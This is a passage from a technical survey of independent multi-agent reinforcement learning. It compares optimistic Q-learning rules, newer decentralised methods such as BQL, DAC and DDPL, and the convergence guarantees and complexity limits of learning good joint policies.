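In the partly random climbing game, this scoring method picks the right action, a, by a narrow margin. With a partner who always matches, a earns 11 every time and scores 11. Action b earns its maximum of 14 half the time and averages 7, so it scores ½ × 7 + ½ × 14 = 10.5. But if (b, b) gave a reward of 16 or −2, which has the same average, b would score 11.5 and the agent would wrongly prefer b.

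### How the rules compare

In 2012, Matignon and colleagues ran these rules on the same games, along with win-or-learn-fast policy hill climbing (WoLF-PHC), which isn't optimistic and comes from work on competitive games. A WoLF-PHC agent keeps ordinary Q-values and a separate set of action probabilities. It changes these probabilities slowly while it is doing better than its average policy would, and quickly while it is doing worse. The table gives the share of 500 trials that ended at an optimal joint action.

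| Learning rule | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing game, fixed payoffs | Climbing game, partly random | Climbing game, fully random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 97% | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| WoLF-PHC | 0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

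All three optimistic rules solve the climbing game when rewards are fixed, but they perform differently when rewards are random. In the fully random version, each joint action gives one of two rewards, so even a perfectly coordinated pair receives its highest recorded reward only half the time, and F(a) no longer distinguishes luck from coordination. Matignon and colleagues count a result of 58% as a failure.

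These percentages are close to the best each rule can do, because the researchers tuned exploration for each one by trial and error. Plain and hysteretic Q-learning needed a temperature that fell at the right speed, while the other three worked with constant exploration.

Larger teams widen the gap between learning rules. In the version of the penalty game for several agents, every rule succeeded in at least 91% of trials when payoffs were fixed, even with five agents. With random payoffs and five agents, recursive FMQ still succeeded in 94% of trials and hysteretic Q-learning in 56%, while distributed Q-learning never succeeded. Hysteretic Q-learning succeeded in only 14% of trials with four agents, but the exploration schedule and trial length also differed, so the higher rate with five doesn't show that adding an agent helps. The difference suggests that the result depends heavily on tuning.

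Recursive FMQ performs best here, but it works only in games with one state. The other four rules were also tested on Boutilier's coordination game, which has six states, a safe route and a better route. With fixed payoffs and a penalty of −100 for a mismatch, distributed and hysteretic Q-learning found the better route in all 200 trials, while WoLF-PHC found it in 8%, hardly more often than plain Q-learning. When the safe route paid 14 or 0 at random instead of a fixed 7 and there was no penalty, distributed Q-learning always took the safe route, and the other three always found the better one. With both the penalty and the random payoff, hysteretic Q-learning did best, finding the better route in 39% of trials.

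The *pursuit* tasks are messier and probably closer to real applications. Two predators chase one prey on a 10×10 grid whose edges wrap around. To catch the prey, both predators must stand next to it, and then one must step onto its cell while the other stays put. The reward is 10 for a capture and −50 for a collision or for stepping in without support. A random action replaces one intended move in five. After 10,000 training trials of 1,000 steps each, hysteretic Q-learning and WoLF-PHC made about 40 captures per trial, and distributed Q-learning made about 25. Plain Q-learning made the fewest.

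However, counting only captures makes the optimistic rule look better than it is. Over the last 1,000 test trials, distributed Q-learners received 6,109 penalties, hysteretic learners 3,333 and plain Q-learners 2,325. If these counts are accurate, the distributed Q-learners earned about 250 per trial from captures and lost about 305 to penalties, a net loss of about 55 that they would have avoided by not moving. Hysteretic learners had a net gain of about 233 per trial.

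No algorithm in the comparison handles every problem at once. With four predators and very coarse vision, distributed Q-learning failed to coordinate at all. WoLF-PHC had the best average, but it made about 100 captures per trial in three runs and none in the other two.

*Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Lauer and Riedmiller, 2004) proposes a different method that does have a proof for random environments. Each agent keeps a numbered list of values, and all agents agree to use the same position in their lists at the same time. Position 17 then refers to the same joint action for everyone, even though no agent knows what the others do in it. This lets the agents average out random variation in outcomes separately for each joint action. However, the list needs a position for every joint action, so it grows exponentially with the size of the team, and avoiding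 that growth is the main reason to use independent learners.

### Old experience in neural networks

Neural-network versions of Q-learning add another difficulty because they usually train on random batches drawn from a *replay memory*, a store of past transitions. An old transition is as valid as a new one for a single agent in a fixed environment, but for an independent learner it records what an action led to when teammates followed policies they have since abandoned. Jiang and colleagues describe three kinds of remedy.

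- Foerster and colleagues (2017) attach a "fingerprint" to each transition, namely the training iteration and the exploration rate at the time. The network can then learn that the same action had different results at different stages.
- Lenient versions give each stored transition a leniency value that decays, which shifts learning towards fresh experience.
- Agents can take turns to learn, so that nobody else changes while one agent's data comes in.

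Fingerprints fit the definition of fully decentralised learning only loosely because, as Li and colleagues point out, they rely on the other agents' iteration numbers and exploration rates. If every agent follows the same schedule, each could presumably infer these values from its own iteration count, but then someone has to impose the schedule.

Optimism also works badly with neural networks. A network's estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and a rule that learns quickly from increases and slowly from decreases tends to keep the overestimates. Random rewards have a similar effect, but this problem can appear even in a deterministic environment. Li and colleagues blame this overestimation for the weak results of hysteretic Q-learning in their larger experiments.

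### What three newer methods guarantee

Three methods from the group behind Jiang and colleagues' survey have convergence proofs. For each method, either the neural-network version differs from the one the proof covers, or the proof requires something that is hard to obtain.

In **MA2QL** (multi-agent alternate Q-learning), agents take turns updating their Q-values while all the others hold theirs fixed. Each learner faces a stationary environment during its turn, and the process provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily a good one. In the climbing game, agents that start at (c, c) move to (b, b) and stay there, with a reward 4 below the optimum. The guarantee also requires each agent to discard its replay memory and collect new data every turn. This takes too much experience to be practical, so the neural-network version reuses old data.

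**I2Q** keeps simultaneous learning but changes the transitions that each agent learns from. An agent would like to know where its action leads when its teammates respond as well as possible. Jiang and colleagues call these the *ideal transition probabilities*:

$$P\big(s' \mid s, a_i, \pi^*_{-i}(s,a_i)\big), \qquad \pi^*_{-i}(s,a_i) = \arg\max_{a_{-i}} Q^*(s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

Q-learning on ideal transitions provably finds the optimal joint policy. The definition looks circular, because it uses the optimal joint-action values that nobody has. In deterministic environments, I2Q gets around this by valuing moves between states instead of actions:

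$$Q_i^{ss}(s,s') \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{s'' \in \mathcal{N}(s')} Q_i^{ss}(s',s'')$$

Here 𝒩(s′) is the set of states that can follow s′. An agent can learn these values without knowing its teammates' actions, because it sees the states. For each of its own actions, it looks at the next states the action can lead to and assumes that the team will reach the best one. In a random environment, reaching the best next state may depend on chance, and Jiang and colleagues list how to obtain ideal transitions in such environments as an open problem.

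**BQL** (best possible Q-learning) addresses randomness directly:

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \max\Big(Q_i(s,a_i),\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{P}_i(s' \mid s,a_i)}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'_i} Q_i(s',a'_i)\,\big]\Big)$$

P̃_i is a randomly picked transition distribution from those that agent i could face, each of which corresponds to some policy of its teammates. The agent averages over random outcomes for each teammate policy, then takes the maximum over policies. In the partly random climbing game, b is worth 7 on average with a partner who always plays b, 6 with one who always plays c, and −30 with one who always plays a. The maximum is 7, which is below the 11 for a, so the agent correctly chooses a. Distributed Q-learning is the special case with no random outcomes to average over.

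BQL provably reaches an optimal joint policy in both deterministic and random environments if the agent can sample every possible transition distribution. To do that, the agent would need a separate replay memory for each policy its teammates have followed. The neural-network version uses a single memory and relies on changes in teammates' behavior during training for some variety. A batch from that memory mixes several policies, so the agent no longer averages within one policy at a time, which was the step that made the method work.

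### Inferring what teammates were doing

An agent can sort its experience by its teammates' policy even though it never observes that policy. *In-Context Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2025) does this with a method called Return-Aware Context (RAC). RAC assumes that the joint policy changes only between episodes, and it uses each episode's total reward as a label for the joint policy that produced it. Each agent divides these totals into bins, called contexts, and learns a value Q_i(s, a_i, c) for each action in each context c. To act, it rates each action by its highest value across contexts.

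Li and colleagues drop the assumption that policies stay fixed within an episode. In their method, Dynamics-Aware Context (DAC), one network assigns the agent's last few transitions to one of a small number of categories. A second network must predict the next state and reward from the current state, the agent's own action and the category. A category improves this prediction only if it captures something that the state and the agent's own action leave out, and much of that is what the teammates are doing. The agent then rates actions by

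$$\phi_i(s,a_i) = \max_{c} Q_i(s,a_i,c)$$

Li and colleagues compared DAC with plain, hysteretic and I2Q learners on three kinds of task. The first was a matrix game in which the best joint action gives a reward of 8, two safer ones give 6, and a failed attempt to coordinate on the best one gives −12. Plain Q-learners reached only 6, while the other three methods reached 8. DAC's learned ratings for the three actions were 8.03, 5.96 and 5.95, close to the true maxima of 8, 6 and 6.

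The second task was a pursuit game in which two predators receive a reward of 1 for catching the prey together and a penalty P when one attacks alone. All four methods learned it with P = 0. Once P reached 0.3, plain Q-learning failed and I2Q did poorly. Hysteretic Q-learning still worked with penalties of 0.3 and 0.5, though it ended below its best possible level. Only DAC succeeded with P = 1.

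The third was the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a standard benchmark in which each agent controls one unit in a battle. DAC did best on five of the seven maps. It matched plain Q-learning on an easy map, and every method did badly on a hard one called 3s5z. I2Q did poorly on all seven, which Li and colleagues attribute to agents seeing only part of the state.

These results make DAC the strongest of the four for fixed payoffs and heavy penalties, but they don't settle whether it can handle random payoffs. A category can capture anything that the agent's state and action don't explain, including a lucky draw. If (b, b) pays 14 or 0, the network could put the 14s in their own category, and the maximum over categories would then repeat the error of distributed Q-learning. RAC seems more vulnerable to this error, since an episode's high total can come from either teamwork or luck. Longer windows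 should help DAC, but they would also make it slower to notice real changes. In a test with one agent and a wind that shifted every 20 steps, a window of one transition tracked the shifts immediately, while a window of five lagged. Li and colleagues nevertheless prefer longer windows because single transitions are sensitive to outliers.

### Finding the good joint action in the first place

An agent can estimate the value of its actions perfectly and still fail because the team never tries the right combination of actions. *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Balim and Li, 2026) studies this problem for continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint. Agents in such tasks usually draw their actions from a Gaussian distribution, which has a single peak.

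Zhang and colleagues construct a game in which each agent picks a number. Choosing 0 gives roughly no reward, choosing 0.5 or −0.5 gives slightly more, and the numbers in between give negative reward. Only numbers near −0.5 give an agent a chance, at most 0.5% per attempt, of succeeding at its part of the task. Each agent's success can bring the team a very large reward, but the team reaches the goal state only if all agents succeed together. A Gaussian policy centred on 0 can't cover the peaks at 0.5 and −0.5 without also covering the losses between them, so training narrows it until the agent almost always picks 0. They prove that, from a standard starting point, the probability that n agents ever reach the goal is at most 0.45^n, or about 20% for two agents, 2% for five and 0.03% for ten.

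Decentralised diffusion policy learning (DDPL) gives each agent a diffusion model as its policy. The model refines random noise into an action over about 20 steps, and the resulting distribution over actions can have several peaks. To train the model, the agent samples actions from its current policy and weights each one by the exponential of its estimated value, so that high-value actions count for more. Training needs only the state, the agent's own action and the shared reward.

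DDPL had a higher average return than the baselines HASAC, HAPPO and MAPPO on seven of eight tasks, with three random seeds per task. Jiang and colleagues class HAPPO and MAPPO as methods with centralised training, so DDPL beat them with less information.

| Task | DDPL | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two robot hands passing an object | 669 | 532 |
| StarCraft-style battle, 3 units against 5 | 2.00 | 0.86 |
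| StarCraft-style battle, 6 units against 8 | 1.97 | 0.77 |
| Simulated four-legged robot, split between 4 agents | 6,460 | 6,409 |
| Two agents that must tell each other their targets | −10.35 | −9.59 |

The gains on the two battles are large, but the lead on that robot task is well within the variation between seeds. An ablation supports the explanation, since the same algorithm stalled at a return of about 0.65 with Gaussian policies, compared with about 2 with diffusion policies. But DDPL doesn't address shadowed equilibria. Zhang and colleagues rate each action by its value averaged over the teammates' current behavior, the same average that misleads plain Q-learners in the climbing game. Their guarantee is only for an approximate Nash equilibrium. They also didn't compare DDPL with an optimistic learner. The two ideas look compatible, since diffusion policies change which actions agents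 try and optimism changes how agents judge the results.

A third approach gives each agent, before it starts to learn, a model of how others tend to react. Martinez, Li and colleagues (2026) do this with CASTLE, described in *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models*. They restart the simulator from recorded situations and try each of an agent's five possible actions in four runs of five steps, while the other agents follow policies from a stored collection. One network learns to predict the results, including task progress, distances to other agents and reward, from the agent's own history. A second network learns to summarise the agent's local situation.

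Both networks are then frozen. Each agent learns by itself with independent PPO, a policy-gradient method, and the predictions influence its choice of action. This influence falls to zero during training. Keeping it at full strength throughout gave worse results, so the predictions seem most useful for guiding early exploration.

Martinez and colleagues tested CASTLE against six decentralised baselines on three small simulated tasks, using 30 seeds. In Tag, three predators chase a faster prey. In Spread, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. In Adversary, two agents must reach a target without revealing it to an opponent. Only Spread is purely cooperative. Scores are normalised, and higher is better.

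| Method | Tag | Spread | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline on that task | 78.07 | 86.11 | 105.48 |
| CASTLE, pretrained on the other two tasks only | 72.41 | 84.72 | 105.19 |
| CASTLE, pretrained with random and intermediate play from the same task | 88.74 | 92.57 | 105.81 |

CASTLE beat the best baseline on each task only when its pretraining included reasonably skilled play from that task. The margin on Adversary is small enough to be chance. Adding only random play from the target task slightly lowered the scores on all three tasks, so the benefit appears to come from seeing how competent agents respond.

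That requirement also limits how decentralised the method is. The agents exchange nothing once online learning begins, but pretraining needs a simulator that can return to any recorded state, and some of the pretraining data comes from agents trained centrally with MAPPO. Each agent has, in a sense, observed its teammates' behaviour in advance, which robots meeting unfamiliar partners could not do.

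## When is independent learning guaranteed to reach a good joint policy?

Distributed Q-learning provably finds an optimal joint policy in deterministic environments. I2Q and BQL have similar proofs, but these require information that agents can rarely collect. Other theorems cover learners that don't assume their teammates will choose the best actions. Some guarantee only that learning converges, others guarantee that it reaches a Nash equilibrium, and very few guarantee an optimal joint policy.

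### Climbing one objective together

The simplest positive result concerns policy-gradient learners with a shared reward. Each agent shifts its action probabilities in the direction that raises its own expected reward fastest. Since all agents have the same expected reward J, agent i's gradient is simply its part of the gradient of J:

$$\nabla J = \big(\nabla_{\pi_1} J,\; \nabla_{\pi_2} J,\; \dots,\; \nabla_{\pi_N} J\big)$$

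When every agent takes a small gradient step at the same time, the team takes one step of gradient ascent on J, the same step a central learner with the same gradients would take. The agents' simultaneous changes interact, but the interaction shrinks with the square of the step size, so sufficiently small steps still raise J.

The team can still climb the wrong hill. Take the game in which (a0, b0) pays 10, (a1, b1) pays 5 and a mismatch pays nothing. If A plays a0 with probability p and B plays b0 with probability q, then

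$$J = 10pq + 5(1-p)(1-q), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 15q - 5, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 15p - 5$$

Agent A moves towards a0 only while q is above one third, and agent B does so only while p is above one third. With very small steps, the team ends with a reward of 10 if p + q starts above two thirds and a reward of 5 if it starts below. If the starting values of p and q are both uniformly random, 22% of teams end at the worse equilibrium.

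Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extend this argument to some games with individual rewards. Write V_s^i for agent i's expected discounted reward from state s. A *Markov potential game* is one with a function Φ, the potential, such that

$$\Phi_s(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \Phi_s(\pi'_i,\pi_{-i}) = V^i_s(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - V^i_s(\pi'_i,\pi_{-i})$$

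for every agent, every state and every choice of policies. Whenever one agent changes its policy alone, its own expected reward changes by exactly as much as Φ does. A shared reward is the special case in which Φ is the common expected reward. In any such game, agents that follow their own gradients are together climbing Φ.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, agents that all see the state, exact gradients and a small common step size. Within

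$$T = \frac{16\, n\, \gamma\, D^2\, S\, A_{\max}\, \Phi_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5\, \epsilon^2}$$

steps, the agents pass through a joint policy from which nobody could gain more than ε by changing alone. Here n is the number of agents, S the number of states, A_max the largest number of actions any one agent has, and Φ_max a bound on the potential. D measures how badly the starting distribution covers the states that policies visit.

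The bound grows only linearly with the number of agents. It is much more sensitive to the discount factor. Moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies it by about 110,000 if nothing else changes. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 4, or by 64 when agents estimate their gradients from sampled experience, because the bound then grows as 1/ε⁶.

This theorem guarantees only an equilibrium, and its proof shows why. For a single agent that sees the state, a policy whose gradient is zero is optimal, provided the starting distribution covers every state. Leonardos and colleagues show that the same holds for each agent while its teammates' policies stay fixed, so a point where all the gradients are zero is a Nash equilibrium. Different equilibria can have different values, and the proof gives no reason to expect the best one.

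Individual rewards raise two further problems. First, it is hard to tell whether a game has a potential. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two states, in which agent A receives 2 per step in one state and B receives 2 per step in the other, whatever they do. Each state alone is trivially a potential game. But the agents' actions jointly determine the next state, so they play matching pennies over which state comes next, and the whole game has no potential. Second, Φ is usually not the designer's global objective. For example, the prisoner's dilemma is a potential game, but its potential is highest when both prisoners betray each other.

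### Freezing policies while agents learn

A tiny change in a Q-value can flip an agent's preferred action, so the gradient argument, which relies on small policy changes, doesn't apply to Q-learners. MA2QL deals with this by letting one agent learn at a time. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) lets all agents learn at once but keeps their behavior fixed while they do.

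Their *decentralised Q-learning* divides time into long exploration phases. During a phase, each agent follows a fixed baseline policy, except that with a small probability ρ it tries a random action. Because the baseline policies are fixed, each agent faces a stationary environment and ordinary Q-learning works. At the end of the phase, each agent lists the policies that are best replies according to its Q-values, within a small tolerance. If the baseline policy is on the list, the agent keeps it. Otherwise, the agent keeps it with probability λ, called *inertia*, and switches to a random policy from the list with probability 1 − λ. The agent then resets its Q-values and the next phase begins.

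Without inertia, the method can fail. Suppose the team in the 10-or-5 game is at (a0, b1), where the reward is 0. A's best reply is a1 and B's is b0. If both switch, they arrive at (a1, b0), where the reward is also 0, and in the next phase they switch back. With λ = 0.5, there is a 50% chance in each phase that exactly one agent switches, which takes the team to an equilibrium. The chance that the team is still mismatched after ten phases is about 0.1%. From (a0, b1), the team gets 10 if only B switches and 5 if only A switches.

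The general proof works the same way. It requires the game to be *weakly acyclic*, meaning that from every deterministic joint policy, the agents can reach an equilibrium by switching one at a time to a strictly better best reply. Every finite game with a shared reward qualifies, because each such switch raises the common value and the number of deterministic policies is finite. If the longest of these paths has L steps, then from any starting point there is a probability of at least p > 0 that the right agent switches and the others stay put at each of the next L steps. The chance that this fails in M successive attempts of L steps is at most (1 − p)^M, which goes to zero as M grows. Once the team reaches an equilibrium, no agent has a reason to switch.

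The result is again an equilibrium and not the optimum. If the phases are long enough, the agents' baseline policies form an equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. If the phases also grow fast enough, the policies converge to an equilibrium with probability 1. In the climbing game, if neither agent plays action a at the start, the team always ends at (b, b), as it would with MA2QL.

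The theorem also needs every state to be reachable from every other, and ρ and the tolerance to be below thresholds that depend on the game. The climbing game shows why ρ must be small. If agent 2's baseline action is c, agent 1's best reply is b, which pays 6 instead of 5. But agent 2's experiments sometimes turn that 6 into −30. Once agent 2 experiments more than 12% of the time, c pays agent 1 more on average, and the agents stay at (c, c), which isn't an equilibrium. Agents that don't know the payoffs can't compute this threshold. Jiang and colleagues describe a later version that still converges when each agent has its own phase schedule, as long as the phase lengths don't differ too much.

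### From any equilibrium to the best one

An equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum, but an agent at a bad equilibrium cannot detect this from its Q-values, because its policy is already a best reply to its teammates' policies. To leave, it needs evidence that the team could do better. In *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2019) use the agent's memory of its past performance as that evidence.

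This method keeps the exploration phases but changes what happens between them. After each phase, an agent scores its baseline policy by adding up the policy's Q-values over all states. It compares this score with its *aspiration level*, which is the best score from the last W phases minus a small tolerance. An agent that meets this level usually continues as in decentralised Q-learning, but picks a completely random policy with a small probability η. If it falls short, it picks a random policy with a much larger probability κ. Because the agents share a reward, they do well or badly together, so they tend to search and settle at the same times without exchanging any information.

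If the scores were exact and every agent could tell whether the team was at an optimum, the long-run share of phases spent there would be at least

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \eta_i}{\sum_i \eta_i + \prod_i \left(\kappa_i / |\Pi_i|\right)}$$

where |Π_i| is the number of deterministic policies that agent i has. The sum is the rate at which agents wander away from an optimum. The product is the chance that all of them land on a particular optimal joint policy in the same phase. The team can make its share of time at the optimum as large as it likes by reducing η.

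The real algorithm approximates this process closely when the phases and the window W are long enough. The theorem guarantees an optimal joint policy with probability at least 1 − ε in the long run. The agents never settle permanently because they keep experimenting. Convergence with probability 1 requires fixing the aspiration levels in advance at a value that separates the optimal policies from all others, so that value must be known beforehand.

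This guarantee covers random environments, unlike that of distributed Q-learning, and its agents don't observe each other's actions. It pays for this in time. Yongacoglu and colleagues simulated two agents with two states and two actions, so each agent has four deterministic policies. One of the 16 joint policies is optimal and three others are inferior equilibria. In one set of runs, agents that missed their aspiration always chose at random (κ = 1), and the formula's lower bound can be set beside the result:

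| Chance η of a random policy when satisfied | Share of time at the optimum | Lower bound from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43.2% | 38.5% |
| 1% | 77.6% | 75.8% |
| 0.5% | 86.4% | 86.2% |
| 0.1% | 95.2% | 96.9% |

The close match suggests that the team finds the optimum essentially by random search with a memory. A random draw hits the optimum once in 16 phases on average, which takes about 80,000 steps at the 5,000 steps per phase used here. With ten states and three actions, two agents have about 3.5 billion joint policies, and the same search would take about 17 trillion steps. Best replies between the random draws may shorten the search, but the theorem doesn't depend on them.

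The window in the proof is also far too long to be practical. It must be long enough that the team almost certainly visits an optimum within it, even at the slowest rate of experimentation. For the last row of the table, that means more than 280 million phases, compared with the 50 used in the simulation.

### Updates that should never make the team worse

Theorems about Q-tables have little relevance to the neural-network policies that most people train. Independent PPO, a policy-gradient method, often performs well but has no comparable guarantee. In *Decentralized Policy Optimization*, Su and Lu (2022) attribute the lack of a guarantee to an average.

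The *advantage* A(s, **a**) is how much better a joint action is than the team's usual play in that state. A central learner predicts how J will change by averaging the advantage over everyone's new policies, which gives L^joint. An independent learner can only average over its own new policy and its teammates' old ones, which gives L^i. If several agents update at once, each improving against the others' old policies, the gains they expect may not appear. For example, if both agents in the mismatched pair switch at once, the team still earns nothing. In other games, a double switch can leave the team worse off.

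Su and Lu bound the possible damage. In their method, DPO, D_i is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between agent i's old and new policies in any state. They prove that

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\, \tfrac{1}{N} L^i(\pi_i^{\text{new}}) - M\sqrt{D_i} - C\, D_i \Big]$$

where M and C depend on the largest possible advantage and on γ. Each bracket involves only one agent's new policy, so each agent can maximise its own bracket without knowing what the others do. Keeping the old policy makes a bracket zero, so the maximum is never negative and J never falls. Since J is bounded, its value converges.

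With the constants in the theorem, the guarantee that J never falls is trivial. M equals 2 max|A| / (1 − γ), which is large enough that L^i can never exceed M√D_i. The bracket divides the gain by N but subtracts the full penalty, so every change of policy makes the bracket negative. The best update is therefore always to keep the current policy, which leaves J unchanged.

The practical algorithm replaces both constants with coefficients that adapt during training. This allows larger policy updates, but the theorem no longer covers them. Su and Lu (2024) report in the published version, *A Fully Decentralized Surrogate for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization*, that DPO beats independent PPO and independent Q-learning in most of their tasks. These results are a reason to use DPO, but weak evidence for the theory behind it.

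Their later method, TVPO, penalises change differently. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, an agent with current policy π_i^t moves, in each state s, to the policy π_i that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a_i \sim \pi_i}\big[\,Q_i^{\pi^t}(s,a_i)\,\big] - \omega\, D_{TV}\big(\pi_i,\, \pi_i^t\big)$$

D_TV, the total variation distance, is the share of probability that the agent moves between actions. With a suitable ω, the team's value provably never falls from one update to the next, and it converges. But moving a share m of probability to an action that is better by Δ changes the score by m(Δ − ω), so agents ignore any improvement smaller than ω. The theorem guarantees only convergence, and the end point may not even be an equilibrium. TVPO's implementation replaces ω with an adaptive coefficient. Su and Lu (2025) report in *f-Divergence Policy Optimization in Fully Decentralized Cooperative MARL*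 that this version outperforms other fully decentralised methods on three benchmarks.

Neither method escapes a bad equilibrium. At (b, b) in the climbing game, each agent's Q-value for a is 37 lower than for b, so both keep playing b. Jiang and colleagues list finding a decentralised policy-based method that provably reaches the optimum as an open problem.

### What survives when rewards are individual

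When agents have individual rewards and can't see each other's, each can pursue only its own reward, not the team's total. Theorists therefore usually ask whether such agents reach an equilibrium. Outside special classes like potential games, agents can't generally be expected to reach even an equilibrium.

Jiang and colleagues cite the central hardness result that finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but it may lie at the end of an exponentially long chain of steps. A fast algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would give fast algorithms for the whole class. Decentralisation isn't the source of the difficulty, because a central computer that knows every payoff faces the same problem. A designer who only wants the joint action with the highest total payoff can find it in one pass through a table of payoffs. Finding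 an equilibrium is harder because it requires that no agent can gain by deviating alone.

Theorists therefore settle for a *coarse correlated equilibrium* (CCE), a probability distribution over joint actions from which no agent gains by committing to a fixed action before it learns which joint action was drawn. In the 10-or-5 game, a shared coin flip could send both agents to (a0, b0) or both to (a1, b1). Following the coin earns 7.5 on average, while an agent that commits to a0 earns 5 and one that commits to a1 earns 2.5. The coin flip is therefore a CCE, but it isn't a Nash equilibrium because the agents' choices aren't independent.

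Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), so convergence to a CCE is a weaker guarantee than convergence to a Nash equilibrium. It is attractive because simple learners achieve it. An agent's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by always playing the best fixed action in hindsight. In a game with one state, if every agent's average regret goes to zero, the distribution of joint actions they have played approaches the set of CCEs.

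*V-learning*, which Jin and colleagues proposed in 2021, extends this to games with many states and episodes of H steps. Each agent runs a separate low-regret rule for every state and time step, and keeps value estimates with a bonus for states it has rarely seen. Jiang and colleagues give the number of episodes it needs to come within ε of a CCE as

$$O\big(H^5\, S\, A_{\max} / \epsilon^2\big)$$

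A_max is again the largest number of actions any single agent has, so the bound does not grow exponentially with the number of agents, as a table over joint actions would. The other factors still make it large, and with ten steps, 100 states, six actions and ε = 0.1, the expression comes to 6 billion episodes before constants.

The guarantee applies to a policy that the method assembles afterwards from everything the agents saved during training, not to the agents' final policies. The assembled policy can be correlated, so the agents may need a shared source of randomness to carry it out.

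In games without a fixed episode length, switching from Nash equilibria to CCEs doesn't by itself make the problem easy. *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (D'Andrea and Light, 2026) cites a 2023 proof by Daskalakis and colleagues that even approximating a CCE whose policy depends only on the current state is PPAD-hard in discounted games where two players take turns. It also reports that Farina and colleagues extended this result in 2026 to games in which one player controls all the transitions.

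D'Andrea and Light respond by asking what ordinary learners do achieve, even if their policies never stop changing. They define *adaptive Markov coarse regret* as

$$G_T = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{s} \sum_{i} \Big( \max_{a'_i} \sum_{t \le T:\; s_t = s} \mathcal{A}_i(\pi_t; s, a'_i) \Big)_+$$

where 𝒜_i(π_t; s, a′_i) is what agent i would gain by playing a′_i once in state s, with everyone following the current joint policy π_t from the next step on. The subscript + replaces negative totals with zero. If G_T is near zero, no agent could have gained much on average by always playing one fixed action in some state. The definition avoids a question that makes regret awkward in these games, namely how the teammates would have learned differently if the agent had acted differently.

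G_T goes to zero if each agent has low regret in every state and accurately estimates the value of the current joint policy. The long-run record of states and policies then approaches the set of equilibria that D'Andrea and Light call Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibria. Roughly, in such an equilibrium, an agent that knows the current state but not which of the team's past policies is in use can't gain by replacing its next action with a fixed one.

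They prove that two algorithms achieve this in general finite games:

- An actor-critic method learns continuously, but each agent must observe its teammates' actions. Its proven rate is T^(−r), with r below 1/(2N(d+1) + 4), where d is the largest number of steps it can take to get from one state to another by the shortest route. With two agents and d = 1, halving the bound takes more than 4,096 times as many steps. With three agents and d = 4 it takes more than 17 billion times as many.
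- An episodic policy-gradient method needs only the state and each agent's own actions and rewards. The bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes eight times as many.

The episodic method is close to the one that Leonardos and colleagues analysed. In a potential game, such learners provably come close to a Nash equilibrium. In a general game they have only this guarantee, which is much weaker and doesn't cover convergence of the policies or the global objective. In one of D'Andrea and Light's examples, two agents can each give up some reward to improve the chance of reaching a good state. The total reward is highest when both do so, but once one agent is certain to do it, the other prefers not to.

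### When agents can't see the state

Almost all of these theorems assume that every agent sees the full state. When agents have only local observations, finding an optimal joint policy is intractable in general, even if they share a reward and the planner knows the whole model. Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that this problem is NEXP-complete, even for two agents and a limited number of steps.

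NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P equals NP. PPAD-hardness is a weaker barrier, because a fast algorithm for PPAD would be surprising but has not been ruled out. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem may be undecidable, as Su and Lu note.

The barrier applies to the worst case, so a particular team of robots may face a much easier problem. Policy-gradient learners with a shared reward also keep part of their guarantee, because each learner's gradient is part of the gradient of the same J, so small steps still increase J. But an agent that reacts only to its latest observation can stop at a policy that isn't its best response, so the joint policy the learners converge to may not be an equilibrium.

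## What goes wrong when each agent is rewarded only for its own results?

Agents with individual rewards can each converge to the best policy available to them and still earn a poor total reward. This happens because an agent's own reward doesn't reflect how much its actions reduce the others' rewards.

Suppose ten agents each choose between a shared resource and a private option. If k agents use the shared resource, each of them earns 10 − k, and each of the others earns 1.5 regardless of k. Together, the ten agents earn k(10 − k) + 1.5(10 − k).

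| Agents using the resource (k) | Each user earns | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 33 |
| 5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 19 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The best total is 33, with four users. But a fifth agent can earn 5 by joining them instead of 1.5 by staying out. It gains 3.5 but lowers each of the four existing users' rewards by 1, so the total falls by 0.5. The agent joins anyway, because its reward doesn't include the 4 that the others lose. The sixth, seventh and eighth agents join for the same reason, though the eighth gains only 0.5 while the others lose 7 in total. A ninth would earn only 1 by joining, so it stays out. Self-interested learning settles at k = 8, where the total is 19.

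At k = 8, the eight users correctly value the resource at 2, and the other two agents correctly value it at 1, which is what they would get by joining. This is a Nash equilibrium. The game is also a potential game, but its potential is highest at k = 8, not k = 4.

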